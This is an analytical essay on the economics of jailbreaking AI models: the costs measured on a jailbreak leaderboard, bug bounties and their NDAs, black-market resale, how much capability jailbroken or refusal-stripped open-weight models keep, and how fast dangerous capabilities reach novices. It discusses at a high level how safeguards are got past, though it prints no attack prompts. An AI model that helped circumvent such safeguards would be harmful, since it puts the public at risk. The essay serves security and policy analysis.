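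Newer models aren't always harder to break. Ten of the expert's candidate jailbreaks were universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer model did no better or did worse. Even without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests when the researchers sent each one ten times.

Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked all of these direct requests before the model began to answer. The ranking doesn't count the harmless requests that such strict safeguards also block, so a developer could rise in the ranking partly by making its model less useful.

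### What the dollar figures mean

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 average by dividing what they spent on Grok 4.5 by the 63 jailbreaks they found, which implies a total of about $3,700. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives a lower average of $24 for cyber alone. The post also wrongly describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The average covers jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

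A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and Timm and colleagues estimated that cost separately. They imagined an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, then checks the promising ones on about a hundred and stops at the first that passes. Roughly,

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

with an upward adjustment when the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of one another. Outside biology, this gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cyber has the highest estimate for Grok 4.5 by this method, $206, although it had the lowest average. One likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea, which adds to the number of finds without making the first one much easier.

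These estimates change with the assumptions. An attacker who skips the quick first check would spend $719 to $954 on Grok 4.5, while someone who wants an answer to a single question has no reason to pay for a hundred reliability tests. The order of the models stayed the same in every variation the researchers tried, so the ranking deserves more confidence than the amounts. The security company F5 also put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its own security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (August 2026). F5 sells security products, but it had no obvious reason to favour one of these developers over another.

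The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models (more exactly, $14,200) is a statistical minimum. If 1,000 candidate jailbreaks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand such candidates would work. Timm and colleagues converted a limit like this into a cost. They give the same $14,200 wherever they found no working jailbreak, including for Grok 4.5 in biology. The figure therefore depends on the size of the test, and one of the two strongest models could be much harder to break than the other.

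That minimum also applies only to this way of searching. Schechter's definition refers to the lowest cost for anyone, and someone with a better method might spend far less. The researchers deliberately left out the most powerful methods, which adjust an attack in response to how the target behaves. But somebody did find jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at these prices, so the true cost to break those models can't be much higher, at least for an attacker who already has similar software. The estimates exclude the cost of building that software and of replacing accounts the developer bans.

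The biology results may undercount successful jailbreaks. Automated graders decided which answers were harmful, and when people checked a sample, they found that the graders had missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. Ten candidates did pass in biology on Grok 4.3, so the miss rate can't always have been that high.

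All four models now have successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* roughly compares two of the successors. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries on the first model and 50 on the second for an even chance of at least one success. This evidence is weaker because Gray Swan is a security company, and one successful attempt is much less than a universal jailbreak.

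Finding a jailbreak for an open-weight model can cost almost nothing, even when nobody has altered the model. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro gave harmful answers to 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% of requests with a simple jailbreak.

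### Expert time

The cost of finding a jailbreak also includes hours of skilled work, which a computing bill leaves out. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak of its latest defences in more than 1,700 hours, over 198,000 attempts. In April, AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, the unsuccessful testing of Anthropic's defences would have cost more than $340,000, and AISI's jailbreak $1,200.

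Different testers attacked the two companies' models, so the results don't show that Anthropic's were hundreds of times more secure than OpenAI's. AISI also later broke Claude Fable 5 within hours for single questions, and within days for longer work in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS attributes much of the change to a stronger automated method that AISI developed in February. A new method can make many models easier to break at once, even if their safeguards haven't weakened.

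The result also depends a lot on who tests the model. AISI needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Three months later, Timm and colleagues tested it in the same way as the four newer models and found none. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime, but AISI also had methods that the leaderboard left out.

GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result was soon out of date. On August 3, five days after FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this didn't come from a critic of the leaderboard. He and Barton-Cooper don't say how long the jailbreak took to find, so its cost can't be compared with the $14,200.

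### The cheapest model that can do the job

An attacker doesn't care which company's model gives the answer, so the price of a capability is the cost of the cheapest jailbreak among the models that have it. Suppose all four models on the leaderboard could help with an attack. At the average costs, the attacker would pay about $58 for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5, and the strong safeguards on the other models would make no difference. If Grok 4.5 couldn't help but Gemini 3.1 Pro could, the price would be $278. If only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could, it would be more than $14,000 for someone using FAR.AI's method.

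This makes safeguards most valuable on the most capable models, and mainly while those models are ahead. Once a poorly defended model catches up, an attacker only has to pay what it costs to break that one. If the model that catches up is open-weight, the attacker can use an uncensored copy and needs no jailbreak.

### Bounties and their terms

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten test questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered the same top reward but had only five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6. It can also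 pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

Entrants have to apply, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In the 2025 and April 2026 versions, the NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also requires an NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants can't discuss a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

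Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently. It set up a reporting channel for Claude Fable 5 after the US government's intervention in June. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish the finding at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. But Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, so a finder can get either money or the freedom to publish, depending on the subject of the jailbreak.

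Many jailbreaks don't qualify for any reward. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a separate programme, excludes those that only make a model swear or repeat information that a search engine would find. OpenAI considers some more serious flaws case by case, although ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the company described jailbreaks in general as out of scope. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

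Two of the four companies compared buy jailbreaks, and their models held up on the leaderboard, while the other two companies' models were the cheapest to break. Bounties may have contributed to this difference, but companies that pay for reports also tend to spend more on other safeguards, and four companies is a small sample.

These programmes also do not meet Schechter's conditions, because entry is restricted, at least some of the offers paid only the first finder, and the NDAs keep outsiders from learning whether anyone has claimed the money. An apparently unclaimed $50,000 reward is therefore poor evidence that a jailbreak would cost $50,000 to find.

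Software exploits also have brokers, who buy from finders and sell to governments and other customers. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) describes a common arrangement in which the broker pays half the price at once, a quarter after 30 days if nobody else has discovered the flaw, and the rest after another 30. Jailbreaks seem to have no established brokers of this kind. One reason could be that a developer can repair a closed model centrally. Under the same terms, a jailbreak that lasted a week would earn its finder only half the price and leave the broker little time to resell it.

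### Do secrecy rules push finders elsewhere?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the present terms leave finders with two bad choices. They can accept lasting silence or publish a dangerous jailbreak on social media, as many do. They could also sell it illegally, and Anthropic itself has warned that malicious finders may have a reason to do so if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

Another complaint is that developers judge the submissions themselves, often by standards that entrants can't see. A company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to play down a serious failure. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common rating system in November 2026. The system would make grading more consistent, but it wouldn't by itself give a rejected entrant someone to appeal to.

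The evidence that these terms drive people away is mostly anecdotal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite their own experience and critical comments on the discussion site Hacker News, including one from a person who was interested in OpenAI's bounty but thought an NDA was too much to ask. Someone who declines to enter may do something unrelated instead. No one has counted the people who published or sold a jailbreak because of a bounty's terms, and the NDAs would make it hard to do so.

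There is a good case for keeping a jailbreak secret until the developer fixes it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. If a finder publishes a universal jailbreak for biology on Monday and the developer blocks it on Friday, anyone who sees it has up to four days to use it. Screening applicants also makes sense, because a successful entrant obtains dangerous answers.

The case for banning discussion of a jailbreak is weaker after a developer has blocked it, but it doesn't disappear. Shen and colleagues found that in 2023 small changes were enough to revive a blocked jailbreak, and one that no longer works on one developer's model may still work on another's. A permanent ban protects the first developer's users from new variants, but it may also prevent the second developer from learning about the problem.

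Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise. The NDA would permanently cover the full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers. This would keep the most dangerous details secret while giving finders some public credit. The main difficulty is deciding how general the descriptions must be, since skilled readers may be able to rebuild a jailbreak from its basic idea.

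### Could someone profit from selling copies?

Suppose a criminal spends $14,000 finding a jailbreak for a well-defended model and sells copies for $100 each. The criminal needs 140 sales to recover the cost. If the jailbreak works for only a week, a common complaint in Hughes and colleagues' study, that means 20 sales a day. At the rate WormGPT received payments in 2023, 140 sales would take about three months.

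Every sale also increases the risk that a buyer will repost the jailbreak or that the developer will get hold of it. Sellers can reduce this risk by hiding the jailbreak behind a subscription service, but the developer may still notice unusual traffic from their accounts. OpenAI's $50,000 reward equals 500 sales at $100, so a finder who qualifies for the bounty and doesn't mind the NDA would probably do better to claim it. Selling compares better for someone who can't pass OpenAI's screening, or who has found a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic pays nothing.

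For the weaker models, a seller could recover the average cost of $58 or $278 with one to three sales. But a low cost attracts competitors and makes it easier for skilled buyers to find their own jailbreaks, which keeps prices down.

The black-market price is the least certain of the three amounts. Researchers have recorded what sellers charge for subscriptions and what WormGPT's customers paid, but these prices include a model and an interface as well as a jailbreak. There seems to be no reliable record of anyone buying just a universal jailbreak for a leading model. Bounty offers are public, but most payments are secret. The evidence is best for the cost of finding a jailbreak, because testers have reported their spending and hours, but these figures may not apply to a criminal's methods.

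*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) measured black-market prices for software exploits, using data researchers collected by infiltrating a large Russian cybercrime market. It found that prices were at or above those on legitimate markets, and that market activity was strongly correlated with the likelihood that criminals would use a flaw. Similar fieldwork on jailbreaks could show whether a $50,000 bounty is generous or far too low.

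## Does shared know-how add capability or only remove refusals?

The price of a jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing how good the resulting answers are. A jailbreak or an uncensored model can at most restore what refusal training withheld, and it may restore less. Prompts, skills and agent software might add capability, because much of what a model achieves in practice depends on work people do after its main training. If so, trade in know-how could help attackers even when no safeguard fails.

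### Measuring know-how in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such improvements. Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the estimated amount that would have given it the same score without the improvement.

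compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their cases uses PaLM, a family of Google models from 2022. Showing the 62-billion-parameter version a few examples of step-by-step reasoning raised its score on two sets of maths problems by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger version took about 9 times (540/62) as much computation to train. The gain from the examples was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation by at least that factor. The method required no extra training, but the model had to write up to ten times as much for each answer.

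Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. When a technique needed fine-tuning, that typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains also varied by task. One set of tools matched a more than twentyfold increase in training compute on factual questions and maths but didn't improve translation, even though it included a translator.

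These figures are out of date. Developers now train leading models to reason step by step by default, so a user probably gains little by asking for it.

### What shared skills add

Agent skills are easy to test, because researchers can run the same task with and without one. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 87 tasks in eight fields, using 18 combinations of model and agent software. Each combination tried each task three times with skills that people had picked for it and three times without. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

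A typical skill probably helps much less, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, started instead with 98 public programming skills, created ten tasks to suit each one, and ran the tasks on four combinations of model and software. With the skills, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no clear effect.

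With 98 skills and the usual 5% threshold, chance could produce about five significant results, so some of those six may be flukes. The most helpful skill's effect looks real, since it improved nine of its ten tasks and raised the average by 17.7 points. It led agents to use a standard software library that they often left out. The most harmful skill lowered the average by 17.0 points. Harmful skills tended to make agents follow the skills' templates instead of the task instructions.

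In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to a marketplace user's experience. For 23 of the *SkillsBench* tasks, they searched two public collections and gave each agent the skill ranked most relevant.

| Test | Skills | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *SkillsBench* | Picked for each task | 33.9% | 50.5% |
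| Han and colleagues | Public programming skills | 76.6% | 76.9% |
| Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Top marketplace match | 36.2% | 42.0% |
| Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Top marketplace match | 29.0% | 40.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B | Top marketplace match | 17.4% | 14.5% |

On the same 23 tasks, the hand-picked skills raised GPT-5.5's success rate to 49.3%. The marketplace skill gave it a little under half of that gain, while the share for DeepSeek's model was nearly three-quarters. Qwen, the weakest of the three, had two fewer successes in 69 attempts with the marketplace skill, which could easily be chance.

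The same skill can also help one agent and hurt another. In an exam-scheduling task, the skills favoured a demanding mathematical method. DeepSeek's model had solved the task all three times without the skills, but ran out of time on every attempt with them. GPT-5.5 succeeded with the same skills and agent software. In one run, it switched to a simpler method when the recommended one failed.

Skills helped most in fields where training seems to cover the practical steps poorly. In *SkillsBench*, they added 28.8 points in natural science and 18.9 in cybersecurity (based on just seven tasks), but only 11.6 in software engineering. Short, focused skills did far better than exhaustive ones, which added almost nothing.

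When three leading models wrote their own skills before starting a task, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. But Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, found that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could write skills about as useful as those of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Their models worked from records of agents' earlier attempts, which probably explains the better result. If so, the valuable part of a skill is what somebody learned by trial and error, and even a weak model can now write that down for others.

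### Do newer models need less help?

On familiar work, newer models gain less from a better harness, the software around an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published scores for different harnesses on tests of fixing software bugs. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a harness of about a hundred lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

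Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten Chinese models in *Beyond the Model*. On bug fixing, an elaborate harness beat a minimal one by about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model in the test and by 2.7 for the strongest. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found the same pattern in machine-learning engineering. It suggests that models have already learned habits the harness used to supply, because developers now train them on agent work.

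The pattern was the opposite when agents had to build a whole program from scratch. Only the newest models consistently benefited from the elaborate harness, which raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7%. But a feature that shortened the agent's record of its own work lowered the same model's score by 4.9 points, apparently because the shortened record left out details the agent needed later.

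A model also has to be good enough to use shared know-how. In a bug-fixing test by Lin, Wu and colleagues, improved skills added 19.3 points for a mid-range Qwen model, but 4.4 for a weaker one and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across their tests, the weak model opened the relevant skill about a quarter of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models.

Strong models may gain less because they have fewer mistakes left to fix. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), supporting software raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 0.49 to 0.75 and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 0.76 to 0.87. Although the first gain is more than twice as large, the software removed about half of each model's errors. The paper attributes most of the improvement to latent competence, such as following the required format or keeping track of earlier observations. Ordinary code also did more of the task for the weaker model.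 That part of the work is an ability of the whole system, and no prompt would have drawn it out of the model.

The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) treats the idea that weaker models gain more as only a hypothesis, because the studies differ too much to combine. In *SkillsBench*, GPT-5.5 gained 16 to 20 points, while the weakest Gemini model gained only 4. Shared know-how is therefore likely to lose value first for routine programming and last for specialised work that models have had little training on, which probably includes some kinds of serious misuse.

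### What a jailbreak costs in quality

It is difficult to check whether a jailbroken model's answer to a dangerous question is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions in maths and biology. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. Their measure is the share of normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

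jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak is calculated only on questions the model answered, so the tax measures the quality of the answers and not how often the jailbreak works.

Some jailbreak methods barely reduced a model's accuracy in maths, while others removed up to 92% of it. A loss of that size would take one Llama model from solving 94% of a set of school problems to solving fewer than 10%. Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. How often a method got answers did not predict how good those answers were, so a seller's screenshot of a model complying is weak evidence that the product is useful.

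Newer results look different. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five multiple-choice science tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to think. The best automated attack reduced its accuracy by only about 2%.

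Many of these jailbreaks disguise the question, so a weak model may not understand it. Stronger models can understand it and still have enough capacity left to answer. That could explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from larger models in 2025, although the two studies also used different jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks in the newer study came from expert testers and bounty hunters, so they are a better guide to a capable attacker than to someone copying a prompt from a forum.

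Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test of longer tasks, where the model acted as an agent, a selection of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore hinder an attacker who wants a working program much more than one who wants a fact. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, still advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable, which is an unflattering conclusion for the company.

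### What survives in an uncensored model

Removing refusals, when done well, barely reduces a model's general ability. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores for six open-weight models on a broad multiple-choice exam. Four scored slightly higher after their refusals were removed, and the largest drop was 2.1 points. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports changes between −4.2 and +0.9 points across 42 models altered by abliteration, a common name for removing refusals. Nearly all of them also became less likely to refuse harmless requests.

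Multiple-choice exams could miss damage to a model's ability to do longer work. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), an altered Llama model scored 0.81 on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, compared with 0.87 for the original. The margins of error overlap, so the true loss may be smaller. Researchers made all of these alterations, and amateurs may do worse.

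An altered model can keep its knowledge and still give different advice. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a draft paper, compared altered and original models from two families on a betting task. The altered models bet on a rise 7 to 12 percentage points more often and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they reviewed their own decisions. Fewer signs of uncertainty could mislead a novice, who depends on them more than an expert does.

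### Hidden or absent?

A capability is hidden if the model has the knowledge or skill but doesn't show it. It is absent if no prompt, jailbreak or set of tools would draw it out of the model itself. A model can fail a test in either case.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers tried to make models lose particular facts. The models did badly when they had to state the facts unaided, but picked the right answer from a list 90.8% of the time. An intact model scored 96.2%, so most of the knowledge was still there. The paper also cites earlier work in which further training on unrelated material restored seemingly lost knowledge. That training can't have taught the missing facts, so the model must have kept them.

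Fine-tuning on the subject itself is harder to interpret, because it can add new ability as well as restore lost ability. In the chemistry study, further training improved the altered Llama model, probably by more than removing its refusals had weakened it, so some of the improvement may have been new ability.

Developers can try to keep a model from learning a skill by leaving the relevant material out of training. Moonshot did this for cyberattacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Most of the ability survived, presumably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill.

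A jailbreak can't recover knowledge that Kimi K3.1 Pro never learned. But Struppek and colleagues found that a simple jailbreak got past its refusals almost every time, so an attacker can easily use the abilities it still has. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much of the lost ability fine-tuning would restore. Replacing exactly what Moonshot removed would raise the model's score on this test by 9.5 points, though new training could raise it further. An attacker might not need to train the model, because much of the missing material is public and could be supplied in a skill or a set of reference documents. Leaving material out of training may work better in subjects that depend more on scarce, specialised facts.

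### Why developers' tests have to guess

A developer tests a model before release, but other people keep finding better ways to use it afterwards. If their improvements have a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some dangerous task, the model will eventually perform that task like one trained with five times as much computation. The developer can't test those improvements before release because nobody has invented them yet. Results for skills and harnesses are also uneven, so a poor score with one setup doesn't rule out a good score with another.

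Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which the developer applies protective measures before a model reaches a level of capability the developer considers dangerous. The EU code of practice similarly calls for a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation in the tests and for later improvements. It also requires signatories to match the elicitation skills of misuse actors.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing a model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available at the time. To account for later progress, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a new assessment once six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Retesting comes too late for an open-weight model, so its developer has to estimate correctly before release how much later techniques will add.

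### Which goods help whom?

Jailbreaks and uncensored models restore abilities that refusals had blocked, and they matter most to people who already know what to ask for. The restored abilities may add little to what other tools offer. For example, weaker models could match the output of the jailbreak that led to Claude Fable 5's suspension. But a jailbroken strong model can also be the best tool available. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat the older Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks.

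Prompts mostly bring out ability that the model already has. Skills and agent software do this too, but they can also add ability when they contain working programs or facts that the model lacks. A fine-tune can do either. People gain most when they have a reasonably capable model and a specialised task they don't know how to set up. An expert may already know the procedure, and a beginner may not be able to tell a good skill from the many that make no difference.

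A packaged service could solve the beginner's problem by combining a jailbreak with well-chosen software. The seller would have to make the two work together, and the 40% average loss in the agent test suggests that this is still difficult. It should get easier if stronger models continue to lose less performance when jailbroken.

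## How fast does a dangerous capability become available to people who lack expertise?

When a company releases a closed model that could help with something dangerous but has safeguards to block that help, an expert may get past the safeguards in a few days. A novice usually has to wait until someone packages a jailbreak for others to use, or until an open-weight model can do the same thing and someone removes its refusals.

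### Two routes to a novice

Let T be the number of days between the closed model's release and the first day a novice can use the capability. A simple model of the two routes is

T = min(a + b + c, L + s)

where

- a is the time it takes someone to find a jailbreak that unlocks the capability
- b is the time until the finder shares it
- c is the time until somebody packages it for novices
- L is the lag until anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model
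- s is the time it takes someone to remove that model's refusals and share the result.

T is the smaller of the two sums because a novice can use whichever route opens first. If a and b are 30 days each and c is 23, the jailbreak route takes 83 days. If L is 195 days and s is 7, the open-weight route takes 202 days, so T is 83 days.

The values of a, b and s are assumptions. The 23 days is the average time jailbreaks took to get from chat groups to websites in 2023, in Shen and colleagues' data. This is the closest thing to a measurement of c, though a prompt on a website isn't always a finished product. 10a Labs counted uncensored models but didn't measure how soon they appeared after the originals. Since removing refusals can take minutes, s may be only a day or two, which would hardly change the total.

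A patch matters much more. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, companies can usually patch a jailbreak once they learn about it. If the developer patches it on day 70, the jailbreak never reaches novices and T rises from 83 to 202. If the patch comes on day 90, novices have the capability for a week, lose it, and get it back on day 202. They then keep it, because nobody can patch or recall weights that people have already downloaded.

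| Assumptions | Jailbreak route | Open-weight route | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 83 days | 202 days | 83 days |
| Patch on day 70 | Closed | 202 days | 202 days |
| Expert finds a jailbreak on day 1 | 54 days | 202 days | 54 days |
| Well-defended model, a = 180 | 233 days | 202 days | 202 days |
| Open-weight lag of 64 days | 83 days | 71 days | 71 days |

The average of T can be misleading. If the developer has an 80% chance of blocking the jailbreak in time, T averages 178 days, but the actual value is 202 days if the developer succeeds and 83 if it fails.

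The starting values also fit 2023 better than 2026. Public jailbreaks could work for months in 2023, but forum members in 2026 complain that they last a week at most. If the finder shares a jailbreak on day 60 and the developer blocks it on day 67, a packager who needs 23 days will finish long after it has stopped working. A seller today would probably have to keep the jailbreak private and build it directly into a service. Suppose the seller finds a new one every 30 days, needs three days to install it, and can then use it for seven days. Customers would first get access on day 33 and would have it about a quarter of the time after that.

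When several closed models have the same dangerous capability, how soon people without expertise can use it depends on which model's safeguards are easiest to break. One careless company can therefore make the capability available to everyone sooner.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several organisations measure L, but they don't all count the days in the same way. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that in December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the closed leaders overall. Raschka matched each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a general index. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the same level 93 days before December 3. But the formula uses the lag on the day people could first download the model. Moonshot had published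 the weights 29 days before December 3, so that lag was 64 days.

Other major releases in Raschka's comparison were 71 to 175 days behind. Amazon's Ergo had the longest of these lags. It came out in December 2026 with a lower score than Kimi K3.1 Pro already had, so it doesn't affect T, which depends only on the first open-weight model to reach a given level.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined several cybersecurity tests into one index, on which the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI seems to have calculated the lag by counting from those release months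 to October, when it published the estimate.

GLM-5.3 was available well before October. In mid-August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If it kept to that schedule, people could download the model at the end of August, between four and five months after the April models. The worked example's L of 195 days is therefore probably too long. An L of 140 days would shorten the open-weight route from 202 days to 147.

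Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI, have also measured the lag. CAISI's measurement is in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI's are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Every lag in the table ends at the release of the weights.

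| Source | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | Overall | 64 days |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
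| Lee and Barry, recounted | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated network attacks | About 5 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind overall but five months behind on simulated attacks, probably in part because Moonshot had left hacking material out of the model's training. In CAISI's tests, however, GLM-5.2 was further behind overall than in cyber. A developer's training choices can lengthen or shorten the lag in cyber. Z.ai, for example, deliberately let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities.

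The lag in cyber capabilities shortened between 2025 and 2026. AISI measured it at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and at four to seven months by mid-2026. AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the lag has stayed about the same since.

### What the lags leave out

Comparisons of open-weight and closed models make the open-weight route look slower than it is. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so people with better skills and supporting software might do more with them. The comparisons also overstate how useful closed models are to criminals. CAISI measured the closed models' capabilities with classifiers and other outer safeguards switched off, but criminals have to use the public versions with those safeguards on. An open-weight model with a lower score may therefore already be more useful to them.

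The need for hardware can delay access. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that few novices own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes an August 2025 estimate that models that fit on a home graphics card match the best models within a year or less. Someone who runs everything at home may therefore wait several months longer. Renting computing power is cheap, though. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they resembled. A renter gives up some privacy, since the hosting company could notice the activity and close the account.

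Models with similar average scores can also differ in a specific dangerous skill. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking ability or lost track of a long plan. On CAISI's test of building exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

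Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. Within about five months, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, close to Mythos Preview's 165. This one case doesn't show that the next large advance will spread as quickly.

### The time to prepare

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown offer an explanation of why capabilities spread with a delay. As chips and training methods improve, a model of a given quality costs less to train, so more organisations can afford one (the access effect). But the same improvements let the richest developers train better models than before (the performance effect). Those developers therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later.

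Releasing open weights expands access much more suddenly than this account suggests. Only one company has to pay for the training, and everyone else can download the model the day it is released.

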